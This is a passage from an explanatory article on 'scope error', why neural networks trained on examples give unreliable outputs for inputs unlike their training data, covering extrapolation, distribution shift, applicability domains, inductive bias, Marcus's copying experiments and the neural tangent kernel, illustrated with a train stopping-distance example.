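# Why neural networks fail on inputs unlike their training data: scope error, its causes and its detection

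## How a network learns from examples, and what a scope error is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. Its makers specify its behaviour with examples rather than rules. They collect inputs paired with the right outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the constants until the function closely reproduces those outputs. Networks made this way read handwriting, estimate the toxicity of chemicals and locate runways in camera images. They are usually reliable on inputs that resemble the examples, but can be badly wrong on other inputs. A network still returns an answer in those cases, because a function has a value for every input it accepts, and the answer may give no sign that the input was unlike the examples. A person who relies on a wrong answer of this kind makes a scope error.

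### Fitting a function to examples

Regression means predicting a number from other numbers. Predicting a category, such as "cat" or "truck", is called classification, and most of what follows applies to it too. Morgan and Jacobs (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Materials Science*, write the regression problem as Y = F(X) + ε, where X stands for the measured features of a case, Y for the quantity of interest and ε for random noise that averages to zero. The function F is unknown, and the aim is to approximate it from recorded pairs of X and Y.

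Take a train whose brakes slow it by a steady half metre per second, every second. From a speed of x metres per second it needs x² metres to stop, whether it was rolling forwards (positive x) or backwards (negative x). Suppose an engineer does not know this formula and has only a table of speeds and stopping distances. Linear regression would fit a straight line a + bx, which suits these data poorly. A neural network with one hidden layer is more flexible:

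f(x) = c + v₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + vₘ·max(0, wₘx + bₘ)

Each max term is a hidden unit. It multiplies the input by a weight w, adds a bias b, and passes the result through an activation function, in this case the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output layer multiplies each unit's value by another weight v, sums the results and adds a final bias c. The graph of a single hidden unit is a hinge that is flat at zero on one side of the point x = −b/w and a straight slope on the other. A sum of enough hinges can closely follow any smooth curve over a limited range. Without the activation function, the sum would be a straight line, however many units it had.

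The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and training consists in choosing them. The usual yardstick in regression is squared loss, (f(x) − y)² for a single example, averaged over all the examples. Gradient descent lowers this loss in small steps. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives, one for each parameter, and each derivative gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. A step moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

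new value = old value − η × derivative

The factor η is the learning rate, which the engineer chooses. Large networks have billions of parameters, so nudging each one separately and measuring the effect would be impractical. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one pass. It applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back towards the input, and at each layer it reuses the derivatives already computed for the layer after it, closer to the output. Strictly, "backpropagation" means only this computation, though many people use it for the whole of training.

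One step on a network with a single hidden unit shows the procedure. The network starts with w = 1, b = 0, v = 1 and c = 0, and the example is x = 2, y = 4. The hidden unit gives max(0, 1·2 + 0) = 2, and the output is 1·2 + 0 = 2. That is 2 too low, so the loss is 4.

The backward sweep starts at the output, where the derivative of the loss is 2 × (2 − 4) = −4. The bias c is added directly to the output, so its derivative is also −4. The weight v multiplies the hidden value 2, so its derivative is −4 × 2 = −8. For w and b, the −4 is multiplied by v, which is 1, and by the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 because its argument is positive. The derivative for b is therefore −4. The weight w multiplies the input x = 2, so its derivative is −4 × 2 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new values are w = 1.08, b = 0.04, v = 1.08 and c = 0.04. The output at x = 2 rises from 2 to 2.416, and the loss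 drops from 4 to about 2.51.

The same step also changed the function at other inputs. At x = 6 the output rose from 6 to about 7.08, although the example contained no information about a speed of 6. At x = −2, where the hidden unit gives zero, the output rose only from 0 to 0.04. So every update also changes the output at other inputs, by amounts that depend on how the network is built, and later examples can correct the result only in the regions they cover.

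### Test sets, support and two kinds of change

Engineers normally divide their data into three parts. They run gradient descent on the training set. They use the validation set to make decisions that gradient descent does not make, such as how many hidden units to use or when to stop training. They use the test set once, at the end, to estimate the error on fresh cases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes guidance for regulators who assess computer models of chemical properties. Its *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) warns that any leak from the test set into the building of a model will very likely make the model look better than it is. Separating the data mainly guards against overfitting, in which a network fits the accidents of its particular sample.

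It does not guard against a change of setting, because all three sets usually come from the same source. The training distribution is the process that produces the examples, and its support is the region of input space in which it can produce them. If the engineer's records come from a shunting yard where no train exceeds 3 metres per second, the support is the interval from −3 to 3, and every test case lies in it too. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would never, or almost never, produce it, as with a speed of 20 metres per second in this example.

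Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, a textbook on feedforward networks, put the reason into a formula. As the number of examples grows, the average squared loss approaches

∫ (f(x) − F(x))² p(x) dx

where p(x) is the density with which the training distribution produces x. The density acts as a weight on the error. Training will accept larger errors where examples are rare if it can thereby reduce errors where they are common, and outside the support, where p(x) is zero, an error of any size costs nothing. A test set from the same source has the same p(x) and the same blind spot. In aviation this is already a practical obstacle to certification: Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, argue that held-out data cannot carry a safety case for a neural network alone, since good results on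 a finite test set may say little about inputs that the set does not cover.

Some writers apply "OOD" to whole datasets instead of single inputs. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls test data out-of-distribution whenever the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs from the one in training. Under this definition, a yard that starts running more trains at 2 metres per second and fewer at 1 produces OOD data, even though the training data covered all the speeds it runs. The term also doesn't specify what has changed, as *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for systems that learn by trial and error.

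Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur, while the rule that links input to output stays the same. For example, the trains leave the yard and run at 20 metres per second, and x² still gives the stopping distance. Concept shift is a change in the rule itself. If ice halves the braking force, a train at 2 metres per second needs 8 metres to stop instead of 4. The network still returns 4, and the error can't be detected from the speed because that speed is ordinary. Fresh measurements of stopping distance would reveal it. Adding rail temperature to the data as an input would also reveal it, because the icy day would then count as an unfamiliar input. Whether a shift is covariate or concept therefore depends partly on what the engineer chose to measure.

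A classifier may also receive an input that belongs to none of its classes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents that researchers use to train and test document classifiers, calls this semantic shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, instead uses the term for a change in some hidden factor that the input variables may not show clearly. The class names of a real dataset are not enough to determine its support. The audit found that other researchers had used receipts and business cards as out-of-distribution documents for this collection, even though its "budget" category contains receipts and its "resume" category contains business cards.

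In real data, changes in the inputs and changes in the rule tend to occur together, but the size of one is a poor guide to the size of the other. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a regression benchmark on ecosystem fluxes such as evapotranspiration, measures them separately. The inputs changed least in prediction across time, more across places, and most across temperatures. To isolate the change in the rule, the benchmark reweights the test cases so that their inputs match those of the training data, then measures the rise in error that remains. For evapotranspiration, this remaining rise was pronounced across time and across temperatures but smaller across places, so it did not follow the same order as the change in inputs.

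Such reweighting needs inputs that occur in both sets, so it cannot help beyond the support. The yard's records cannot show whether x² holds at 20 metres per second. It does, but somebody has to supply that fact about trains from outside the records. *From Approximation to Emergence* identifies the most common mistake in this area as labelling a shift without checking whether the supposedly stable part is believable. That check is especially hard for covariate shift far from the data.

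### The curve beyond the data

Suppose a ReLU network fits the yard's records well, so that its output stays within a few centimetres of x² for speeds between −3 and 3. Each hidden unit is a hinge, so the fitted function is made of straight pieces, and beyond the last hinge it is a single straight line. If this line has height 9 at x = 3 and a slope of 6, the slope of x² there, then the network computes 9 + 6(x − 3), or 6x − 9, for speeds above 3.

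At x = 6 it returns 27, where the train needs 36 metres. At x = 20 it returns 111, where the train needs 400. The shortfall is x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)², which is one centimetre at a speed of 3.1, nine metres at 6, and 289 metres at 20. Trained networks have somewhat different slopes, so these figures are idealised, but x² eventually outgrows any straight line.

The problem predates the ReLU and also occurs without it. Reed and Marks trained a network with five hidden units and a smooth S-shaped activation function, tanh, on 50 points spread evenly over the first half-cycle of a sine wave. Their plot shows a good fit near the data and a poor one elsewhere. They conclude that, for networks that approximate functions, generalisation usually means interpolation, and that success at interpolation does not imply any ability to extrapolate.

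### What makes it a scope error

A model's scope is the set of inputs for which the training examples, together with the assumptions built into the network, give good reason to trust its output. A scope error is an error caused by using the model on an input outside that set.

Several circumstances combine to produce a scope error. The yard's records contain no speed near 20, so they do not determine the output at 20. A curve that follows x² up to 3 and then does something else would fit them just as well. The network still returns 111, in the same format and to the same number of decimals as its answer for a speed of 2. A signalling engineer, who has seen the network give correct answers in the yard for a year, then puts the signal 111 metres from the buffers.

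The failure could have been prevented at any step. Measurements at high speed would have determined the curve there. So would knowing that stopping distance is a quadratic function of speed, because a polynomial of degree N has only N + 1 coefficients, so three exact points are enough. (Reed and Marks remark that it is far from obvious how to use such knowledge in a standard training procedure.) A warning attached to the number might have prompted the engineer to check it, and an engineer who knew the top speed in the yard could have rejected the number even without a warning.

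Concept shift, by contrast, can make every output wrong even when no input is unusual. It is best to keep this failure separate from scope error, because the training data does contain examples near the input, but they are out of date.

A model's scope can differ from its support. The yard has no records at 3.1 metres per second, but the ordinary assumption that stopping distances do not jump gives fair reason to trust the output there, and the output is in fact accurate to within a centimetre. Assumptions built into a model can extend its scope much further. Reed and Marks describe an image-recognition system whose internal representation stays the same when the image rotates, so its makers can train it on pictures in one orientation and use it on pictures in another. Conversely, a part of the support with very few examples may lie outside the scope, because large errors there can add little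 to the total training error. The edge of a model's scope is also blurred, because "good reason" comes in degrees. This is a weakness of the definition that some rival definitions do not share.

### The names in the literature

"Scope error" is not a standard term in machine learning. Searching for it mostly turns up programming advice about variables used where they do not exist. Researchers study the failure under other names, which are not synonyms because they define the failure by different criteria.

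Extrapolation error is the term closest to the mathematics. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the average loss of a model f against the true function g when the inputs come from P, a probability distribution over inputs outside the support. The definition is exact, but the size of the error depends on the choice of P. It does not depend on whether anyone relies on the output. The same network has a small extrapolation error if P covers speeds from 3 to 3.1 and an enormous one if P covers speeds from 3 to 20.

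Practical guides use "extrapolation" more loosely and are more pessimistic about it. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020) describes a model that predicts neurological impairment after brain tumour surgery. The model was trained on patients aged 30 to 90, so doctors should not expect it to be accurate for children. The guide also claims that the vast majority of machine-learning models are incapable of extrapolation. *Constructing Impactful Machine Learning Research for Astronomy* (2023) likewise equates use "outside the scope of the training data" with extrapolation, but says only that most models are poorly suited to it. The advice to doctors is sound, but "incapable" is too strong as a general claim, because Xu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a ReLU network recovers a linear function everywhere.

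Some researchers measure extrapolation from the finite set of training examples instead of from the distribution behind them. They take the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the examples, and count anything outside it as extrapolation. Using this measure, Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, find that every test image in standard image collections lies outside the hull of the training images. For CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs, the distance ranges from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter. Networks classify most of these images correctly, so they routinely succeed at extrapolation in this sense. This does not contradict warnings that networks extrapolate poorly, because test images come from the same distribution as the training images, and an image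 can easily lie inside the support of a distribution but outside the hull of a sample from it. Yousefzadeh and Mollick speak of extrapolation within a scope that the training set defines, and they do not expect a CIFAR-10 classifier to interpret radiology images.

In 1994, Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* described "novel" inputs, ones that differ significantly from the training data, as an important potential source of errors in industrial use. Chemical regulation also addresses this problem. Toxicologists use models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure, and the principles that the OECD (2004) adopted for such models require each to have "a defined domain of applicability", because a model can be reliable only for certain types of structure, property and mechanism. Under the 2023 framework, if a substance is clearly outside the domain,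 the regulator should normally not consider the prediction further. There are exceptions, for instance when an experiment is technically impossible and the regulator still needs a number. Morgan and Jacobs discuss the same idea for materials science.

This is the established term closest to scope as defined above, because it concerns how reliable a prediction is for a kind of input. There is still no agreement on where the boundary lies. The framework prescribes no particular method for drawing it, and states that a model generally performs better within a narrower domain. According to *Applicability domain*, an article on the same family of models, existing techniques use so many different definitions that it is almost impossible to compare models.

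The word "scope" comes from software engineering. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018), a white paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, divides the uncertainty in a model's output into three layers: the model's inaccuracy, the poor quality of some inputs, and scope compliance. It builds on Kläs's earlier work with Anna Maria Vollmer. An application scope is a population with limits in time, space and kind, such as all valid traffic signs in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. Scope compliance is the likelihood that the model is currently being applied to a member of that population. A model tested on German signs and used on American roads is outside its scope. A model used only in Germany also ends up outside its scope over time, because the signs change; more than 40 were added, altered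 or withdrawn in 2017 alone. Kläs therefore counts concept shift as a breach of scope.

This notion is easy to build into a safety argument. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) adds the probability of out-of-scope use to the failure rate from testing. That probability rises with time, and engineers can estimate it from records of where a fleet has driven and how often signs change. If a sign detector fails on 1% of cases within its scope, 2% of its use is out of scope, and we assume it fails on all of that 2%, the overall failure rate is 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or almost 3%. Most of the risk then comes from cases that the test did not cover. The weakness of this method is that the makers decide the intended scope, which may be wider than their data support.

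Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, use "scope" in yet another sense. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which f is correct, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω gives the true answer, and they call everything else "out-of-model-scope". They object that nobody can say exactly where "out-of-distribution" begins. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 93.7% of the original test images correctly and made the images brighter. It was still right on 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. It is not obvious at which factor the images stop belonging to the distribution, but anyone with the right labels can tell which answers were wrong. A line drawn at any factor would also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, since the classifier fails on 6.3% of the unaltered images and succeeds on most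 of those brightened by a factor of 2.

This definition is hard to improve on for scoring a warning system after the fact. It is less useful to the signalling engineer, who would have to know the stopping distance at 20 metres per second to find out whether 20 is in scope. It also counts a lucky guess as in scope, and an unlucky miss as out of scope even when the input lies among thousands of good examples.

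The phrase "out-of-model-scope" has since gained another meaning. Valentin and colleagues, who work on networks that locate runways during a landing, call an input out of model scope when the network's internal features include too few of those that matter for the task, such as runway edges. This can happen even with an image well within the conditions the system is meant for.

The table uses the train example to show the differences. The application scope, in Kläs's sense, is trains in the yard, on dry rails, at up to 3 metres per second. The model scope is defined as in Guérin and colleagues, with an error of up to half a metre counted as correct. For the comparison, the network now also fits poorly at speeds around 1.5 metres per second.

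| Case | Output (m) | Truth (m) | In the support | In the application scope | In the model scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, dry rails | 4 | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1.5 m/s, dry rails | 3 | 2.25 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 m/s, icy rails | 4 | 8 | yes | no | no |
| 3.5 m/s, dry rails | 12 | 12.25 | no | no | yes |
| 20 m/s, dry rails | 111 | 400 | no | no | no |

Only the last row is a plain scope error. At 1.5 metres per second the network is inaccurate, and an ordinary test set would show it. On icy rails the rule has changed. At 3.5 metres per second the engineer has gone beyond the records, but the prediction still holds. There was some reason to expect this, since the speed is close to those in the yard and stopping distances change smoothly.

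## Why training does not determine the answer where there are no similar examples

The yard's network returned 111 metres for a train moving at 20 metres per second. The yard's records gave no reason to prefer that number to the correct 400, or to 9. The argument for this applies to any flexible network that learns from a finite set of examples:

1. The training loss depends on the network's function only through its values at the training inputs.
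2. A flexible network can compute many functions that agree at those inputs and differ elsewhere.
3. All of these functions have the same loss, so the loss gives no reason to choose one over another.
4. Training nevertheless ends with one particular function. Something other than the examples must have selected it from the rest.

When several functions fit the training examples equally well, the inductive bias determines which one the network learns. This bias includes the architecture, the starting weights and the route that the training procedure takes through the possible weights. Some engineers also add a term to the loss that penalises large weights, and this penalty favours some of these functions over others. It is part of the bias too, because it reflects the engineer's preference and not a fact about what the network is modelling.

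We can check premise 2 with the yard example. For speeds above 3, the idealised network computes 6x − 9. Adding a hidden unit, max(0, x − 3), with an output weight v changes this to 6x − 9 + v(x − 3). Up to a speed of 3, the new unit outputs zero, so v doesn't affect the network's answer for any of the yard's records. If v is 0, the answer at a speed of 20 is 111 metres. If v is 17, it is 400 metres, which happens to be right at that speed but not at others. If v is −6, the answer is 9 metres at every speed above 3. All three networks fit the records equally well.

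Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, give an exact version for inputs made of bits, where each bit is +1 or −1. Suppose that bit xᵢ is +1 in every training example, and that f is a function that fits them. Then

f(x) + (1 − xᵢ)Δ(x)

also fits them, whatever the function Δ may be, because 1 − xᵢ is zero on every example. Their setting gives the learner every input in one part of the domain and none from the rest, so a shortage of examples in the familiar part cannot explain a failure in the other.

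A distant output may still be right, but the examples alone would not explain why. Strictly speaking, the same is true between two neighbouring records, say at speeds of 2.0 and 2.1, since a function could do anything in the gap. But there the engineer only has to assume that stopping distances do not jump, and can narrow the gap by collecting more records in the yard. At a speed of 20 the engineer needs a much stronger assumption, which no number of further records from the yard can replace.

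### How a bias selects a function

A small voting problem shows the selection at work. Three voters each vote +1 or −1, and a network must learn which side has the majority. In the training data, voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1. The true majority function is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2

which contains a product of three votes. The function

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

gives the same result on every training example and needs products of only two. Abbe and colleagues find that several kinds of model prefer the second formula, because they settle on the function of lowest degree that fits, which roughly means the one that multiplies as few inputs together as possible. They prove this for three simple classes of model, when the target depends on only a few of the inputs, and observe it in experiments with some Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. If voters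 1 and 2 vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, the majority is −1, but the lower-degree formula gives +1. Voter 3 wins alone.

Neural networks do not always prefer low-degree functions, however. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) shows that this preference can disappear when inputs take more than two values and the network receives them as plain integers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports a case with ordinary bits, in which a Transformer was trained to output 1 only if all 20 input bits are 1. Half of the training inputs were all ones, and the other half had a single zero somewhere among the first 15 bits. The lowest-degree function that fits these data ignores the last five bits, because they are always 1 in training. The trained Transformer did use those bits, reaching 100% accuracy on inputs with the single zero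 among them.

The paper's explanation is that Transformers prefer functions with short programs in a small language that mirrors their operations. Whichever account is better, these results do not undermine the argument from the four premises, because several answers fit the data in both tasks. The models' biases led them to a wrong answer in the vote and the right one in the 20-bit task.

### Why universal approximation does not help

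Universal approximation theorems establish that, for any continuous function, such as x², and any closed and bounded region of inputs, some neural network with enough hidden units stays within any chosen tolerance of the function everywhere in that region.

We can estimate the size of such a network for stopping distances. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives f″h²/16 as the smallest possible error of a function made of equal straight pieces, where f″ is the second derivative of the target and h is the width of a piece. For x² the second derivative is 2, so pieces can be about 0.28 metres per second wide if we allow an error of one centimetre. About 142 of them cover all speeds from −20 to 20. A modest network can therefore give the right answer at 20, and an engineer who knew the formula could set its weights by hand.

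But the theorem does not imply that training on the yard's records will find those weights. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) made this objection to psychologists who cited the theorems in support of neural networks as models of the mind. The proofs concern what networks can represent, not what they can learn. They also show only that some network can approximate a given function, and that network may be larger than the one being trained.

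The theorem also provides a network only for a bounded region, which must be fixed in advance. The hand-built network is accurate up to a speed of 20 and continues in a straight line after that. Rocha and colleagues point out that adding layers does not remove this limit, because the outermost pieces still extend indefinitely. They distinguish two conditions that a network must meet to be right far from its training data. The architecture must be able to represent the target, and the training data must determine which of the representable functions is the target. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth curve with fifty teeth, but if its training data cover only three, it will not produce the other forty-seven.

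Universal approximation, if anything, makes the difficulty worse. Two exact points determine a straight line, so a model that can represent only straight lines has just one way to fit them. A network that can represent almost any function can fit the same points and still give many different outputs elsewhere. Xu and colleagues note that training by gradient descent constrains such flexible models, so their outputs far from the training data need not be arbitrary in practice.

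### An input that is always zero

Hidden unit j in the first layer receives the sum

zⱼ = bⱼ + wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼₙxₙ

before it applies its activation function. Let δⱼ be the derivative of the loss with respect to zⱼ. As in the earlier example with one hidden unit, the derivative for the weight wⱼᵢ is δⱼ multiplied by the input xᵢ, so a training step is

new wⱼᵢ = old wⱼᵢ − η δⱼ xᵢ

If xᵢ is zero in every training example, its weight's update is zero at every step, however large the error, so the weight keeps its random initial value. When xᵢ is non-zero in a later input, the network multiplies it by this random weight and adds the result to the sum, just as it does with trained weights.

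The usual exception is weight decay, a common addition to training that multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. An unused weight then shrinks towards zero, and the network comes to ignore its input. This may be safer, but the data did not determine the new value any more than it determined the random one.

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, provides a real example, because many pixels near the border have zero intensity in every image. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) examines these "dead pixels" in a Bayesian neural network, which averages the predictions of many weight settings in proportion to their probability given the data. Training does not change the probabilities the researchers assumed for the weights attached to dead pixels. If noise then makes the border pixels nonzero, those weights add noise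 to the output, and the averaged prediction degrades much more than that of a single network with the most probable weights. Under the usual assumption that weights centre on zero, the most probable value for an unused weight is zero, so the single network behaves as it would under weight decay.

Inputs that are always zero may be rare and easy to deal with, as the paper concedes, but its result extends to any linear dependence among the inputs. If two pixels always have equal intensity in the training data, their weights receive equal updates, so training never changes the difference between the weights. That difference affects the output for any image in which the pixels differ. If an input is always 1, its weight receives the same updates as the unit's bias, so training cannot separate the effect of the input from that of the bias. In general, each training step changes a unit's incoming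 weights only in directions that the training inputs span.

The output weight v in the yard, in the next layer, has the same problem. The derivative of the loss with respect to v is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output multiplied by max(0, x − 3), which is zero for every record.

### Marcus's copying task

In 1998 Marcus used this property of the updates in a dispute over whether people reason with rules over variables, such as "for any x, the output is x". Some researchers hoped to explain the same abilities with networks that contain no such rules. Marcus proposed tasks in which people apply a rule freely to new cases and asked whether the networks would too.

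His later book chapter, *Relations between Variables*, gives a compact version. A network is trained to return the same four-digit binary number it is given, using the examples 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, which all end in 0. When the input is 1111, people answer 1111, but the trained network generally returns 1110.

Two facts about backpropagation explain the result. On the input side, the last digit is zero in every example, so the weights that lead from it never move. Marcus calls this input independence: whatever the network learns about the other inputs, it does not transfer to the weights of this one. On the output side, the weights into an output unit change by

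η × (t − o) × o × (1 − o) × h

where t is the target for that unit, o its current output between 0 and 1, and h the activity of the hidden unit at the other end of the connection. The targets and outputs of the other output units do not appear. Marcus calls this output independence.

For the last output unit, t is always 0. If its output starts at 0.5, the product of the three middle factors is −0.125, and the step lowers the weights from all active hidden units. Later steps continue in the same direction, so the unit learns to stay off, while the other three output units learn to copy their digits. The output units can influence one another through the hidden layer they share, but Marcus argues that this is not enough, because each output unit must still learn separately how to respond to the hidden activity. When the input 1111 arrives, the last input digit adds an untrained contribution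 to the hidden units, and training has not linked that digit to the last output.

Marcus ran the experiment with ten binary digits. A network with ten hidden units easily learned to copy all 1,024 possible inputs when it trained on all of them. When it trained only on the even numbers, whose last digit is 0, it did not copy the odd ones. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers or the order of the examples made no difference.

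In the notation used earlier, the last output can be x₄Δ(x) for any function Δ and still fit the training data, since x₄ is zero throughout training. Copying corresponds to Δ = 1 and "always 0" to Δ = 0, so it would be misleading to call the network's answer a mistake in reasoning. Marcus himself calls it "a perfectly reasonable induction", since the last digit of the output was never 1 in training, but he objects that people make a different one.

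Untrained weights don't fully explain the failure. In another experiment, an additional input told the network whether to copy a four-digit number or to invert it, turning each 1 into 0 and each 0 into 1. The network first learned to invert all 16 numbers, which changed the weights from the last digit. It then learned to copy only the numbers that end in 0, and it still failed to copy 1111. Its training had included numbers that end in 1, but only for inverting, so the underdetermination argument still applies to copying them.

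Marcus calls this region the training space. An input lies inside it if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination is new. Thus 0110 is inside and 1111 is outside. The training space is larger than the support, and predictions inside it can still be wrong. In the voting problem, each voter voted −1 in some examples, so the case where voters 1 and 2 both vote −1 lies inside the training space, but the lowest-degree function gets it wrong. Marcus says only that networks sometimes generalise well within the training space.

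The result also depends on how the network receives the number. Suppose the entire number enters through a single input, and the network is a single linear connection, output = w × input. Training on one example, such as 2 → 2, sets w to 1, and the network then copies every number, odd or even, however large. It succeeds because it can only multiply its input by a constant. For the same reason, it could not learn an irregular list, such as a telephone directory.

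### Overlap between old inputs and new ones

Defenders of neural-network models of the mind accepted part of this analysis. Learning changes particular weights, so a new input can benefit from it only if the input activates some of the units that those weights connect. In this sense, generalisation depends on overlap between the representations of new and old inputs. But they replied that the raw inputs don't have to overlap, because the network can learn overlapping representations in its hidden layers.

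A network might have a separate input for each level of loudness. If it learns patterns of loud sounds and then receives a similar pattern of soft ones, no input is active in both cases. But if an earlier stage recodes each sound as louder or softer than the one before it, the two patterns become identical, and what the later layers learned about one applies to the other. General experience with sound might well produce such a stage before the task begins.

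In one of Marcus's own simulations, hidden overlap produced a sensible generalisation, but further training easily weakened it. Marcus trained a network to predict the next word of a sentence, using "John loves Mary", "John loves Susan", "Bill loves Mary" and "Bill loves Susan". When given "John blickets", which contains a new verb, the network activated both "Mary" and "Susan" to about 0.70, far above any other word. Marcus then continued the training with "John blickets Susan" alone. The activation of "Susan" rose and that of "Mary" fell, whereas a person who heard the sentence would be unlikely to conclude that John cannot blicket Mary.

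The reply is right that a new raw input may have a familiar representation, and this rules out the strongest reading of Marcus's claim. But either earlier data or the network's design has to produce the useful overlap, and in the copying task neither did. Rocha and colleagues similarly attribute the failure to architectures that represent each item by parameters fitted to that item, and they reject the general claim that neural networks cannot apply a rule to new items. As a counterexample, they cite a network with a separate memory that learned rules about sameness and difference and applied them almost perfectly to new items.

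### The theorem on identity effects

Marcus's argument relies on simulations and an inspection of the update equations. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, prove a closely related claim as a theorem, which makes its assumptions explicit. Their task is to tell whether the two letters of a word are the same. In the training data, words such as AA and GG are rated 1, words such as AG and LM are rated 0, and no word contains Y or Z. A person who sees these examples will say that YY is good and YZ is bad.

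Let L(D, w) be the score that a learning method gives to the word w after training on the data D. Let τ be the operation that swaps Y and Z in the second position of a word and changes nothing else, so that τ(YY) = YZ. The theorem has two conditions:

- τ(D) = D: the swap leaves the training data as they are.
- L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w): if we apply the swap to both the training data and the test word, the score stays the same.

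It follows that YY and YZ receive the same score, and the proof takes one line:

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w)

The data meet the first condition because they contain neither letter. Whether the learning method meets the second depends on how the letters are encoded. Suppose each letter enters the network as a list of 26 numbers, with a 1 in that letter's place and zeros elsewhere (a one-hot encoding). The swap then exchanges two inputs. If the network's starting weights are independent draws from one normal distribution, a network that starts with the weights of those two inputs exchanged is as likely as the original. Neither input is active in training, so the two networks go through identical training, and one gives YZ the same score that the other gives YY. A single network may score the two words differently by chance, but over many random starts the scores have the same distribution,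 so the network has no systematic tendency to score YY higher.

Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove that gradient descent meets the second condition whenever the swap acts on the encoded words as a rotation or reflection. The proof assumes that the starting weights are suitably symmetric and that any penalty on the first-layer weights is the sum of their squares. They also prove a version for recurrent networks, which read the letters one at a time through the same weights. Sharing weights between positions therefore does not help if a letter is new in every position. It may well help when a value is new in one position but familiar in another, which could partly explain why the Transformer handled zeros among the last five bits.

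*Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (Tupper and Shahriari, 2016) had already tested the prediction. With one hidden layer and one-hot letters, YY and ZZ scored about 0.3 on average, against nearly 1 for AA. Mismatched words with Y or Z scored between about 0.3 and 0.5. Networks with two or three hidden layers also failed to distinguish the matching words from the mismatched ones.

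The later experiments compared encodings. Each network trained on 24 matching and 48 mismatched words, and the researchers repeated every test 40 times. When letters were encoded as one-hot vectors or random orthogonal vectors, the networks showed no sign of having learned the rule for Y and Z. A third encoding represented each letter by three active bits out of 26, so Y and Z could share bits with letters the networks knew. With this encoding, YY and ZZ scored higher on average than YZ and ZY. The generalisation was only partial, but it is what one would expect from the argument about overlap.

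Better encodings move the limit but do not remove it. If the vectors have enough components, one can construct two artificial "letters", α and β, of equal length and at right angles to each other and to every letter in the training data. The theorem then applies to them, and the network cannot distinguish the matching pair αα from the mismatched pair αβ. Brugiapaglia and colleagues acknowledge that one may object to such inputs because they do not encode real letters.

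### What the examples contribute at a distance

Always-zero inputs and unseen letters are extreme cases because training leaves some weights unchanged. In the more ordinary case of a speed of 20 in the yard, training has changed most of the relevant weights a great deal. To understand this case, we need to know how a training step on one example changes the output for another input.

A small training step on an input x′ changes the network's output at an input x in proportion to the neural tangent kernel (NTK) value k(x, x′). To compute this value, we take the derivative of the output with respect to each parameter at both inputs, multiply the two derivatives for each parameter, and add up the products.

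The single-unit network from the worked example of backpropagation had w = 1, b = 0, v = 1 and c = 0. At x = 2, the derivatives of its output with respect to w, b, v and c are 2, 1, 2 and 1. At x = 6, they are 6, 1, 6 and 1. This gives k(2, 2) = 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10 and k(6, 2) = 12 + 1 + 12 + 1 = 26. The learning rate was 0.01 and the derivative of the loss was −4, so the predicted rise from the kernel at x = 6 is 0.04 × 26 = 1.04. The actual rise was about 1.08, slightly more because the step was not infinitely small. Training on the example at a speed of 2 changed the output at 6 more than twice as much as the output at 2.

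In an ordinary network the kernel changes as the weights change. In an extremely wide one, with suitably scaled random starting weights, it stays almost constant throughout training. If gradient descent then minimises squared loss in very small steps until it has fitted the data, the final function is

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

The terms have the following meanings:

- f₀(x) is the output of the untrained network at the new input x.
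- X stands for all the training inputs and y for their targets, so y − f₀(X) is the list of errors that the untrained network makes on the examples.
- K is the table of kernel values between every pair of training inputs. Multiplying by its inverse, K⁻¹, turns the errors into one coefficient per example and allows for the fact that the examples influence one another.
- k(x, X) is the row of kernel values between the new input and each training input. It determines how strongly each coefficient counts at x.

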